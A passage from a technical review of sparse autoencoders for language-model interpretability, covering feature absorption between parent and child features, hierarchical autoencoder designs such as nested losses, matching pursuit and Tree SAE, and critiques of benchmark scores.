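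A latent's recurrence doesn't show that it is a basic feature, either. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari et al., 2026) examines which properties of a latent predict whether it will reappear with another seed. On Pythia-70m, the best single predictor was the latent's similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary, and latents in crowded regions were more stable. This similarity ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency.

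Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions represent important concepts that every run has to cover. But latents that have absorbed the same parent would also crowd together, because they share its direction. Training may produce these latents just as reliably. Their experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

### Whether lost parents return

Peng and colleagues tested the hierarchical prediction directly on three labelled datasets: 200,000 English words with their first letter and first two letters, 69,182 cities with their country and continent, and about 123,000 species with their classification from kingdom down to genus. For each category, they chose the latent and activation threshold with the best F1 score on part of the data, then measured F1 on the rest.

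The average F1 was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents for every level of all three hierarchies. The number of parent-child pairs in which the parent and child each had their own good latent also grew with autoencoder size. For cities, the researchers had to embed questions such as "what continent is Paris in", since no autoencoder reliably detected the continent from the name alone. This may be because the embedding of a city's name doesn't always represent its continent.

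The prefix "a" shows the predicted loss and return, starting from the hedged latent described earlier in the autoencoder with 512 latents. The table gives the share of test words with each two-letter prefix on which a latent was active. It describes each latent's direction in terms of the directions in the largest autoencoder:

| Latents in the autoencoder | Decoder direction | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
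|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | mostly "a", with a little of each child | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 0.92 "a" + 0.10 "ah" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | 0.85 "ab" + 0.36 "a" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 | 0.84 "ap" + 0.34 "a" | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 | 0.79 "as" + 0.36 "a" | 3% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| 131,072 | "a" | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, the parent latent is inactive on many of the words that activate the children's latents, and the children's latents contain part of the parent's direction. This is absorption, with a δ of about 0.4. In the largest autoencoder, the parent latent is again active across the whole family, and separate latents for the four children are active on 75–87% of their words. The directions in the last row are pure by construction, because the largest autoencoder serves as the reference, but the activation rates are independent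 evidence.

Among the latents that best matched "a" and its two-letter prefixes, the median cosine similarity between directions also fell, from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072. If two latents each contain 0.38 of a shared direction and are otherwise perpendicular, their similarity is 0.144, so the mixtures in the table would produce about the similarity measured at 32,768 latents. The near-zero similarity at 131,072 suggests that the largest autoencoder stores mostly child-specific parts.

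But k had also changed, from 32 at 2,048 latents and 64 at 32,768 to 128 at 131,072. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller autoencoders a k of 128 as well, they no longer lost the parent. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. The return of "a" may therefore not be due to size, since the extra active latents might have been enough.

Finally, they searched the largest Gemini autoencoder for hierarchies without using labels. They counted a pair if the parent latent was active on at least about 70% of the texts that activated the child latent, and at least five times as often on those texts as on texts in general. The child latent also had to be active on at most half of the texts that activated the parent latent. After removing links that skipped a level, they had 114,762 pairs, in chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns, or music, jazz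 and John Coltrane.

Like activation coverage, this search misses any pair with full absorption. It shows that many parents and children can be active together in one dictionary, but not how many pairs it misses because of absorption.

### Why the two bodies of evidence disagree

The autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B showed more absorption at larger widths. They decompose the activation vector of a single token in the middle of a language model, which also has to carry information for later layers. An embedding describes a whole text and is the model's final output. The two kinds of vector may differ in how many features are active and in how freely the strengths of parents and children vary.

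The sparsity settings also differ, since Peng and colleagues increased k with width, whereas Leask and colleagues kept L0 at around 40. This may explain why the two groups decomposed latents in opposite directions. In GPT-2, a large autoencoder's latents were combinations of pieces that resembled a small autoencoder's latents, while in the embedding models, small autoencoders' latents were combinations of the largest one's. If adding width without adding active latents produces combinations, the atomic theory would predict both results. The Gemma-2-2B results also fit this explanation, because absorption became rare at an L0 of 160 or more.

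The two groups also measured different things. A parent latent that has no false positives but misses 30% of the inputs it should fire on still has an F1 of 0.82. The count of parent-child pairs required only an F1 above 0.6, which such a latent reaches even if it misses 57% of those inputs. Average F1 could therefore rise with width while absorption continued.

Allowing more active latents also has drawbacks. In the autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, it closed the gaps in the parent latents but made those latents active on many unrelated tokens. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents were stable across seeds at a k of 64, 56% at 128 and only 3% at 256. At 256, most latents had stopped activating, and only about 16% of the rest were stable. A k of 256 is extreme for vectors with 512 dimensions, but Gerasimov and colleagues saw a milder decline between a k of 32 and 80.

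The embedding models show the same tension. Raising k to 128 in the autoencoders with 4,096 latents reduced the share of persistent directions from 73% to 59% for Gemini and from 69% to 64% for Nemotron, although a higher k kept the parent latent for "a" intact. In the theory, the right k is the same for every size, but in practice the best value seems to depend on the size and on what the researcher measures.

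Only an experiment that varies width and k separately can settle the question. Peng and colleagues call language model activations the natural next test. Researchers could train autoencoders with, say, 16,000 to one million latents on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, using the same values of k at every width and several seeds for each combination. First letters would be a good test case because both groups have used them, but the experiment should also include a hierarchy of meaning.

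For each parent latent, the researchers would measure its gaps on each child's tokens, its false alarms, and how much of its direction the child latents contain. If the atomic theory is right, the gaps should shrink as width grows, over some range of k, while false alarms stay rare. If optimising for sparsity causes mixing at any size, the gaps should grow with width at every k, or close only when the parent latent starts to fire on unrelated tokens.

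## Autoencoders designed for hierarchical features

A standard sparse autoencoder treats all its latents alike, so any hierarchy among them can only come from training for reconstruction and sparsity. That training can favour mixing parent and child features, so since 2025 several groups have changed the loss, the encoder or the dictionary's structure. Most of these designs aim to prevent absorption, and some also affect how much of the parent's direction a child latent contains.

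### Nested losses

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the nested autoencoders described above, which change only the loss. If x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the i-th group of latents alone, and the last of the n groups is the full dictionary, the loss is

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²,

plus a small term that revives inactive latents. The groups sit inside one another like Russian dolls, which gives the design its name.

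The earlier example of absorption shows why this helps. Suppose the parent latent belongs to the first group and the child latent only to the full dictionary. When both features are present, the parent latent has an activation of 1 − δ. The full dictionary still reconstructs the input exactly, but the first group returns (1 − δ)a_p instead of a_p + a_c, which gives a squared error of 1 + δ². Absorption still reduces the L1 penalty on this input by λδ. Compared with no absorption, the loss changes by δ² − λδ, which is lowest at δ = λ/2, so a weak penalty causes almost no absorption. In an ordinary autoencoder, even the weakest penalty makes δ = 1 optimal. If n groups contain the parent latent but not the child latent, the best δ is λ/(2n).

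The calculation fixes the parent's decoder direction at a_p, although in practice the first group can also reduce its error by hedging. It also assumes that the parent latent is in an earlier group than the child latent. If both are in the same group, every term of the loss includes either both latents or neither, so absorption does not increase the loss.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on artificial vectors built from 20 features in 20 dimensions, arranged in a tree. An ordinary autoencoder with 20 latents learned parent latents that were inactive whenever a child feature was present. In a nested autoencoder of the same size, the parent latents stayed active, and the decoder directions matched the true feature directions with small errors.

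The next experiment used a small language model trained on children's stories. An autoencoder with 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an autoencoder with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer activated on the two names, which had latents of their own. A nested autoencoder with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for Lily and Sue, but its latent for female names still activated on both names.

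The largest test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents in five nested groups, the smallest of which had 2,048. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK autoencoder of the same size. The nested autoencoder needed an average of one latent per first letter, and the BatchTopK autoencoder needed three. The nested autoencoder explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70%, compared with 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

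The baseline's rate is well above the 22–32% that Zhang, Lin and colleagues found for TopK autoencoders of the same width at the same layer, probably in part because they used a different version of the test. The nested autoencoder's rate is far below both. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 16,000 to 65,000 latents, nested autoencoders stayed stable or improved on almost all measures, while other types often got worse. Adding latents therefore need not cause absorption, even at a fixed and fairly low L0.

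A low absorption rate could also come from latents that are active on too many tokens, since the rate does not count false alarms. In a nested autoencoder with 36,864 latents, a latent in the first group of 2,304 was indeed active about 60 times as often, on average, as one in the last group. About 32 latents were active per token, and 22 of those were in the first group. But false alarms would also hurt probes that read a single latent, and these probes worked better with the nested autoencoder than with a BatchTopK autoencoder at every L0 tested, so most of the improvement seems to be real.

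Bussmann and colleagues found a trade-off in how much weight to give the inner groups. When they weighted each group's loss by the number of latents it added, the reconstructions did less damage to the language model's predictions, but absorption increased. Using three groups instead of five had a similar effect. With ten groups, absorption fell slightly, but the reconstructions did more damage to the predictions and the latents were harder to interpret. They also prevented the losses of larger groups from changing the latents of smaller ones. This reduced absorption at low L0 but made probing and reconstruction worse, as one would expect if the isolated inner groups hedged more.

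### Choosing latents one at a time

Matching pursuit, an algorithm from signal processing, changes the encoder instead. An ordinary encoder computes all activations at once. The autoencoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical* computes them in sequence, using only the decoder directions dⱼ, each of length 1:

1. Start with the residual r = x, after subtracting a fixed offset.
2. Find the latent j whose direction has the largest dot product with r.
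3. Add dⱼ·r to that latent's activation, and subtract (dⱼ·r)dⱼ from r.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new residual, either for a fixed number of steps or until the residual is small.

After each step, the new residual r′ is at right angles to the direction just chosen, because

dⱼ·r′ = dⱼ·r − (dⱼ·r)(dⱼ·dⱼ) = dⱼ·r − dⱼ·r = 0.

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared error falls by (dⱼ·r)² at each step, so it never rises. However, the residual is guaranteed to be orthogonal only to the most recent direction, and a later step can bring back a component along an earlier one.

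This happens, for example, when a parent and child have a cosine similarity of 0.72. Let the parent's direction be p = (1, 0) and the child's whole direction be u = (0.72, 0.69). If the parent has strength 2 and the child has strength 1, the activation vector is x = 2p + u = (2.72, 0.69).

| Step | Dot product with p | Dot product with u | Latent chosen | Activation | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
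| 1 | 2.72 | 2.44 | parent | 2.72 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.48 | child | 0.48 | 0.25 |

The true strengths, 2 and 1, would leave no error. The loop instead gives the parent all the content that the two directions share, and then underestimates the child's strength. The final residual, (−0.35, 0.36), is perpendicular to u but no longer to p. Its dot product with p is negative, and since the loop chooses the largest dot product, it never lowers the parent's activation.

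If the dictionary contains the child-specific part, (0, 1), instead of u, the same two steps give activations of 2.72 and 0.69 and leave no error. Training to reduce the error therefore favours storing child-specific parts, and training an ordinary autoencoder has no comparable effect.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* calls its intended result conditional orthogonality. Each direction in the dictionary belongs to a level of the hierarchy, and directions on different levels must be perpendicular. Directions on the same level may overlap, so "dog" and "cat" can be similar. The paper presents this as a paraphrase of Park and colleagues' hierarchical orthogonality, but in their account the whole vectors for "animal" and "dog" overlap strongly, so conditional orthogonality can hold only if the dictionary stores "dog minus animal" instead of the whole "dog" vector.

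The order in which the loop chooses latents does not show which one is the parent. If the child in the example had strength 2 and the parent strength 1, the dot products would be 2.72 with u and 2.44 with p, so the loop would choose the child first.

The matching pursuit loop does not rule out absorption either. Suppose the parent and child features have perpendicular directions a_p and a_c, both have strength 1, and the dictionary contains a_p and (a_p + a_c)/√2. When both features are present, the second direction has the larger dot product with the input, 1.41 against 1, so matching pursuit selects it first. Subtracting its contribution leaves a residual of zero, so the parent latent never becomes active. Tying the encoder to the decoder prevented this in an ordinary autoencoder, but in matching pursuit the subtraction reduces the parent latent's dot product to zero before that latent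 can be selected.

### Tests of matching pursuit

*From Flat to Hierarchical* tested the method on an artificial tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions. Eleven features had no parent, and three of these had three children each. Parents and children were always perpendicular, while the cosine similarity between siblings was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9.

At 0 and 0.3, matching pursuit recovered all the directions and strengths. At 0.6 it recovered part of the similarity between siblings, and at 0.9 it kept parents and children apart but lost most of that similarity. Ordinary ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders absorbed parents into children. The nested autoencoder avoided absorption in some runs but not others, and it gave siblings negative similarities that the true directions did not have.

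Differences in training favoured matching pursuit. The other autoencoders had to reach an average of 1.36 active latents, while matching pursuit ran until the residual was small or its choice of latents stopped changing. Its training therefore did not reward using fewer latents, and that reward is what encourages absorption. The nested autoencoder was also trained for only 15,000 steps, compared with 40,000 in the original toy experiment. No child overlapped with its parent, so the test did not include the case in the worked example.

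The BatchTopK result shows that absorption can occur even when the limit on active latents is not too low. Earlier experiments left this open because, in the test by Chanin and colleagues, the autoencoder could use slightly fewer latents than there were active features. Here the limit exactly matched the average number of active features, 1.36, and absorption still occurred.

Matching pursuit reconstructed more of the variance in activations from four image models than ordinary autoencoders did with the same number of active latents. The Babel function adds up the similarities between one direction and a group of others. Compared with the other autoencoders, matching pursuit had a higher Babel value across its whole dictionary but a lower one among latents active on the same input. The same pattern appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories. The method therefore keeps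 similar directions in its dictionary but tends not to use them on the same input.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* applies the method to images of handwritten digits and reports that the first latents chosen resembled whole digits, while later ones added pen strokes. For one image of a zero with a stroke inside it, the first two latents were enough to recover the overall shape. This hierarchy is based on size rather than implication, since the same stroke can occur in many digits and so doesn't imply any particular one.

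### Lower error without the true features

These results show that matching pursuit reconstructs well, but good reconstruction does not prove that the latents match features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared matching pursuit with other designs on *SynthSAEBench*'s artificial data. They found that matching pursuit lowered reconstruction error by fitting superposition noise (interference between features that share dimensions) without learning the true features.

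A rough calculation shows how easily a sequential encoder can do this. Among 4,096 random directions, the number of latents in these autoencoders, the best match for an unrelated 768-dimensional residual will still have a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with it. Choosing that latent removes about 1.7% of the remaining squared error, even though it represents nothing in the input. The same can happen at every later step, and training can adjust the directions to increase the gain.

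This problem hardly arises in the small tree, where 20 latents represented 20 features in 20 dimensions, so a correct solution left no residual. *SynthSAEBench* has four times as many features as latents, so even a dictionary of the true feature directions leaves a large residual. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this is why the simple one-pass encoder has been so hard to outperform, despite its theoretical limits. Its activations depend on fixed dot products with the input, which gives it less freedom to fit the residual.

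Experiments on a real language model support this. Cao and colleagues compared several designs with about 24,000 latents each on GPT-2 small. Matching pursuit had the best reconstructions, but it was clearly worse than an ordinary TopK autoencoder on absorption and feature splitting. Its latents were also more similar to one another and harder to interpret, increasingly so as more were active. The evidence is therefore against using matching pursuit in its current form to separate parents and children in language models.

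### A small autoencoder inside each latent

The remaining designs build parent-child links into the autoencoder. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* starts with an ordinary TopK autoencoder whose latents represent general concepts. Each of these top-level latents has its own small autoencoder, called an expert, for more specific concepts. The reconstruction is

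x̂ = Σ (zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ SAEⱼ(Vⱼx)),

where the sum covers the 32 most active top-level latents. The matrix Vⱼ compresses the activation vector to four or eight dimensions. The small autoencoder SAEⱼ has 16 or 64 latents but keeps only the strongest, and Uⱼ maps the result back to the full space. A child latent can be active only if its parent is, and two siblings can never be active together.

This structure follows the account by Park and colleagues. The term zⱼdⱼ represents "dog", and the expert adds what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs, but nothing requires the expert's contribution to be perpendicular to dⱼ. The loss's orthogonality penalty applies to the encoder and decoder directions of different top-level latents, not to a parent and its children.

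The expert could therefore still supply part of the parent's direction while the parent latent's activation falls. The loss discourages this by including the reconstruction error of the top level alone, with a weight of 0.1. This term works like the inner loss of a nested autoencoder. Gating prevents a latent's own children from fully absorbing it, since they can't be active when it is inactive. But another top-level latent, such as one for "corgi", could still absorb "dog".

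This design was trained on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, collected from Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed activations much better than a standard TopK autoencoder with the same number of top-level latents. With 64 latents per expert, it matched a standard autoencoder that needed four times as much computation, because only the experts of active latents have to run.

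The compared reconstructions differ in sparsity, though. With 32 active top-level latents and one child for each, up to 64 latents can contribute to a reconstruction, compared with 32 in the standard autoencoder. Part of the improvement may come from the additional latents rather than the hierarchy.

The first-letter test is less open to this objection because it measures how well individual latents represent a general feature. The design had less absorption than the standard autoencoder, and its absorption grew more slowly as the number of top-level latents increased. It also represented translations somewhat more consistently. An English sentence and its French translation shared about 3.8 of their eight most active latents on the last token, compared with 3.1 for the standard autoencoder.

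One learned family had a parent latent for airports, with children for airports in the United States and for airport size. Another had a parent that responded to words about marriage, with children for engagement and divorce. Divorce is not a kind of marriage, so this parent is best described as "mentions marriage or its end".

### A linked series of autoencoders

In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) treat feature splitting as evidence of a hierarchy. They train four autoencoders of increasing size together, on the same activations, and link most latents to a parent in the next smaller autoencoder. Every 5,000 training steps, they reassign each latent to the parent with the most similar encoder direction. They leave the 20% with the weakest matches without a parent, because not every feature belongs to a hierarchy.

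Each autoencoder has to reconstruct the input on its own. The constraint on a family is an additional loss,

0.01 × ‖parent's contribution − sum of its children's contributions‖²,

where a latent's contribution is its activation times its decoder direction. During training, the method also replaces 5% of parents' contributions at random with the sum of their children's, so that the two become interchangeable.

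This constraint links parent and child but does not separate their directions. Suppose a text about a dog has both features at strength 1, a_p and a_c are perpendicular, and the parent latent contributes a_p. If the child latent contributes a_p + a_c, the difference between the two contributions has a squared length of 1. If the child latent contributes only a_c, the squared length is 2. The constraint therefore favours child latents that include the parent's direction. It also pulls the parent latent towards its children, as hedging does.

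Luo and colleagues trained the series on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of about 50 at each size, and compared it with four independent autoencoders. The absorption score is higher when there is less absorption:

| Latents | Absorption score, linked | Absorption score, independent | Variance explained, linked | Variance explained, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.612 | 0.613 |
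| 4,096 | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| 8,192 | 0.951 | 0.901 | 0.685 | 0.684 |
| 16,384 | 0.922 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.712 |

Linking the autoencoders barely worsened reconstruction. Absorption still increased with size, but more slowly than in independent autoencoders. Luo and colleagues had not designed the method to reduce absorption, and they suggest that hierarchical structure in general may help reduce it.

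They also measured how far each parent latent's activity departed from the rule that a parent should be active exactly when at least one of its children is. The average mismatch was 21.3 with the full method. Removing the constraint raised it to 29.7, while removing the random replacements raised it by only 0.9. A child could still be active without its parent, because the links influence training but don't control which latents may be active.

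In one of the learned trees, a latent for references to time had children for daily and longer timescales, and the daily branch split into "today" and "tonight", "day", and parts of the day. Such a tree makes a large dictionary easier to navigate. But removing "dog" from an activation without removing "animal" would still require subtracting the parent's direction from the child's.

### Tree SAE

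*Tree SAE*, by Cao and colleagues, puts the whole tree in one dictionary. The latents form two or four layers, and each latent has at most one parent, in an earlier layer. A child latent can be active only when its parent is active, and it then has the activation it would have in an ordinary autoencoder.

The gate alone would not prevent mixing, since even a tiny activation of the parent latent opens it. The parent could be barely active while the child supplied nearly all of the parent's direction. The loss prevents this by adding the reconstruction errors from the first layer alone, from the first two layers, and so on, as in a nested autoencoder. A barely active parent would make the first-layer error large.

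A fixed tree would waste latents by giving children to parents that are rarely active. The training method therefore moves inactive children to parents where they could be more useful. It records how much reconstruction error accumulates while each parent is active and divides this total by the parent's number of children. It aims to make the smallest error per child as large as possible.

For example, suppose three parents have accumulated errors of 6, 3 and 1, and there are four children to assign. The best allocation gives three children to the first parent, one to the second and none to the third, so each child's share of the error is 2 under the first parent and 3 under the second. Giving two children each to the first two parents would reduce the smallest share to 1.5. In training, only latents that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens change parents.

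On GPT-2 small, Tree SAE had about as little absorption and feature splitting as nested autoencoders, and both methods had less than the TopK autoencoder. Tree SAE reconstructed the activations more accurately than either. Its decoder directions overlapped slightly more than those of the nested autoencoders but less than those of the TopK autoencoder. With about 6,000 latents, Tree SAE had less absorption than a nested autoencoder, but with 49,000 the two had similar amounts.

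Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, although the design allows it. The main drawback is that many latents are inactive, even with reassignment. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the rigid gate and suggest a softer one. The gate also has the same weakness as activation coverage, and some learned pairs have unrelated meanings.

### A known hierarchy for images

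When the hierarchy is known in advance, the method only has to find the right path through it. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) does this for image vectors from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. It takes the hierarchy from WordNet and represents each class by the average vector of its images, and each broader concept by the average of its children. Its dictionary contains only child-minus-parent differences, such as "mammal minus animal" and "cat minus mammal".

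Like matching pursuit, the search chooses one direction at a time, but it considers only children of the concept it chose last. It also re-estimates the strengths of all chosen directions after every step, which avoids the error left over in the worked example. It follows several paths at once and keeps those with the smallest errors, so that it can recover from early mistakes.

Nguyen and colleagues also derive a minimum number of dimensions. Suppose every difference is perpendicular to the parent, and the b children of each parent form a regular simplex. A hierarchy with L levels below its root then needs

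d ≥ L + b − 1

dimensions. Each of the L concepts on a path down to the lowest parent, counting the root, uses one dimension, and the b children of that parent need b − 1 more. WordNet has 14 levels and at most 25 children per parent in this dataset, so it needs at least 38 dimensions, far fewer than CLIP's 768. The bound is easy to meet because it concerns a single path. It doesn't guarantee that an algorithm can tell different branches apart.

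On artificial data and three image datasets, the restricted search found the correct concepts more often than a standard search through the same dictionary. Classification accuracy was similar with plenty of training images. With only a few images per class, it was higher than that of the other interpretable methods. These results show that knowing the tree helps, but nobody has such a tree for most features in a language model.

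### How the designs compare

| Design | Assumed hierarchy | Perpendicularity | Reconstruction compared with a standard autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | an order of groups, no links | none imposed | slightly worse |
| Matching pursuit | none | each residual to the last direction chosen | better, partly by fitting noise |
| Experts | two levels, one parent per child | a penalty between top-level latents | better, with up to twice as many active latents |
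| Linked series | one parent for 80% of latents | none imposed | about the same |
| Tree SAE | at most one parent per latent | none imposed | better, but with many inactive latents |

Concept pursuit is not in the table because it does not learn a dictionary. It assumes a known hierarchy and perpendicular differences.

Only the comparison on GPT-2 small includes nested autoencoders, matching pursuit and Tree SAE. The papers on experts and on linked series compare their designs mainly with standard autoencoders, and on different layers of Gemma-2-2B. Nested losses have the broadest support, since they reduce absorption on their own and Tree SAE also relies on them. The main evidence for the gate is that it helps researchers identify which latents are parents and which are children.

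The designs differ most when a child feature has two parents, as "short" does with "starts with S" and "adjective". In a nested autoencoder, both parent latents can be active alongside a latent for "short". If the parent latents belong to earlier groups, turning either one off increases the inner losses, which protects both from absorption.

In Tree SAE, the latent for "short" can have only one parent. If that parent is "adjective", the gate turns off the child wherever the word is a noun. If the parent is "starts with S", the gate works for every use of the word, but only the nested loss helps keep the adjective latent active, and only if that latent belongs to an earlier layer. With experts, the autoencoder could learn a separate copy of "short" under each parent, which uses an extra latent and splits the word's meaning between the two. A linked series records only one of the two relations.

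Matching pursuit has no such restriction. If the dictionary stores perpendicular directions for the two parents and the child-specific part, the loop can choose all three. But if the dictionary contains a single direction that combines all three equally, the loop chooses it first, because its dot product with the input is 1.73, compared with 1 for each separate direction. Both parent features then stay inactive.

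Some latents do seem to have several parents. When Bussmann and colleagues traced latents from smaller to larger autoencoders, some matched more than one latent in the smaller one. They kept only the closest match so they could draw the result as a tree. WordNet also gives some concepts several parents. Nguyen and colleagues accept any valid path from the root for these concepts, so their method gets a full score even if it finds one parent and misses the other. The artificial trees used to test nested autoencoders and matching pursuit give every child a single parent, so they can't show whether either design keeps two parents intact.

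## Measuring whether parent and child have been separated

Researchers need a measure of success to compare autoencoder designs. When they generate artificial data, they know every true feature and can check each latent against those features. For language models, they have to rely on indirect scores, some of which are unreliable.

### Scores with known features

In *SynthSAEBench*, the artificial benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the 10,880 hierarchical features form 128 trees, in which each parent has four children and each root has three levels below it. The program generates an activation vector as follows:

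1. It draws a random number for every feature, with weak correlations between them. A feature becomes active if its number exceeds a threshold, which sets how often the feature occurs (from 40% of inputs down to 0.05%).
2. It gives each active feature a random strength.
3. It switches off every child whose parent is inactive, and keeps at most one sibling per parent.
4. It scales each child's strength with its parent's.
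5. It multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results.

About 34 features are active at once. With 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the average direction has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

Two scores measure the quality of the latents. The first pairs decoder directions with true directions, one to one, and averages their absolute cosine similarities. The second treats each latent as a detector for the true feature closest to its decoder direction and averages the F1 scores. The main designs rank as follows:

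| Design | Directions and F1 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Nested | best | poor |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | intermediate, nearly equal | intermediate |
| Matching pursuit | poor | best |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | poor | poor |

The last row comes from a variant with deeper trees, in which the other designs ranked in the same order. But when feature strengths varied widely, the L1 autoencoder matched the true directions best.

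Neither score is very sensitive to mixing between parent and child. Suppose their directions are at right angles and half of the parent's direction has moved into the child latent (δ = 0.5). Both latents still activate on exactly the right inputs, so each has an F1 of 1. The child latent's cosine similarity with its true direction is 0.89, and the average for the pair is 0.95. But removing "dog" with this latent would also remove half of "animal". Since the benchmark records every true feature, researchers could measure how much of each parent's direction its child latents contain, and how often the parent latent is inactive when a child is present.

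Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the benchmark as a minimum requirement, because a design that fails when every feature has a linear direction is unlikely to succeed on a language model. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because nobody knows how many features a real model has, how strongly they correlate or how deep their hierarchies are, and real models may contain structure that no one has thought to simulate. The benchmark also gives parents and children nearly perpendicular directions, so it cannot be used to test what an autoencoder does when the model's vector for "dog" contains its vector for "animal".

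### Scores for language models

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, provide the standard set of tests for language models. For absorption, they use first letters and a calculation in place of ablation, like the variant described earlier. If p is the direction of the letter's linear probe, scaled to length 1, latent i contributes fᵢ(dᵢ·p) along it. Let M be the total contribution of the letter's main latents and A that of the absorbing latents. The absorption fraction for a token is then

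A / (A + M).

*AdaptiveK* (2025), which uses the same test, also reports a full absorption rate, the share of a letter's tokens that meet stricter conditions.

In the family of solutions described earlier, the parent latent contributes 1 − δ along the parent's direction and the child latent contributes δ. If the probe has found the parent's direction, the absorption fraction equals δ. The fraction is more informative than a yes-or-no test, but it measures what latents add to the reconstruction, which can differ from what the language model uses.

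In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Dvořák applied both the calculation and the ablation test to the feature for whether a word is capitalized. The calculation found a single dominant absorbing latent on 12% of 130 tokens, compared with 3% for a random direction. The ablation test found none on 727 tokens in Gemma-2-2B or 273 in Gemma-2-9B, although Gemma-2-9B answered the capitalization question correctly 91% of the time.

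Dvořák concludes that the calculation over-reports absorption here. But the effect is small, and the confidence intervals for 12% and 3% overlap slightly. The ablation test may also miss cases because it requires one latent to have a clear lead. Its result depends, too, on how well the model performs the task. On first letters, the absorption rate from the ablation test rose from 1.1% to 3.0% as the model's accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, while the rate from the calculation stayed near 60%.

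Another common score is k-sparse probing, the accuracy of a linear probe trained on only the k most useful latents. With k = 1, the score drops if the parent latent fails to fire on some inputs that have the parent feature. With a larger k, the probe can combine the parent latent with the child latents that absorbed the feature, so the score can be high even when absorption has occurred.

### Comparing encoder and decoder directions

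Absorption and ordinary overlap between features both tilt a latent's encoder direction away from its decoder direction, so a large angle between the two doesn't by itself show absorption. In the toy model, where absorption causes the tilt, the cosine similarity between the parent latent's two directions is 1/√(1 + δ²), which is 0.89 at δ = 0.5 and 0.71 at δ = 1. In the first worked example, overlap reduced the cosine similarity to 0.8, even though the encoder recovered both strengths exactly.

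Real autoencoders have such angles throughout. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 in most layers of the Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. Autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B had much lower values. Low values are therefore too common to be used to identify absorption.

Comparing each latent's encoder with the other latent's decoder doesn't help either. With absorption, the parent's encoder direction is a_p − δa_c and the child's decoder direction is a_c + δa_p, so their dot product is δ − δ = 0. The dot product of the child's encoder direction a_c and the parent's decoder direction a_p is also 0. An accurate encoder gives the same two zeros when the true directions overlap. The weights alone therefore cannot distinguish a child latent that has absorbed its parent from one that correctly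 represents a model whose "dog" vector contains "animal". Telling them apart requires labelled inputs, to check whether the parent latent stays active on texts about dogs.

### A perfect autoencoder and two damaged ones

Chanin tested the general quality scores in *SAEBench* on autoencoders of known quality. One test used the artificial data described above and compared 35 trained autoencoders, each with 4,096 latents, with an oracle that Chanin built. The oracle's decoder directions were the 4,096 most common true features, and its activations were exactly right. On spurious concept removal, which *SAEBench* calls spurious correlation removal, the oracle scored lower than 11 of the trained autoencoders.

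That score depends on how many latents the test removes. When the test removed 10 latents, the score's rank correlation with the true match of directions was +0.65. When it removed 500, the correlation was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score worse. Targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of about zero when the test removed 10 latents. Both scores also fell during training when the test removed many latents, as if training made an autoencoder worse.

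Chanin also made two damaged versions of a Gemma Scope autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. The first kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder directions among the latents, so each latent added the wrong direction. The second had random weights and about the same L0 as the original.

| Score | Intact | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, larger version | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
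| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious concept removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Automated interpretation measures how well a language model can describe a latent and then predict its activity from the description. Like sparse probing, it uses only the activations, so shuffling the decoder does not change the score. It would also fail to detect when a child latent is active on the right inputs but its decoder direction contains the parent's.

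RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one property of an entity and leave the others alone, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving its language as French. It does use the decoder, but its scoring is wrong for some hierarchical properties. If the two properties are country and continent, moving Paris to Japan should also move it to Asia, yet RAVEL would count the change of continent as a side effect.

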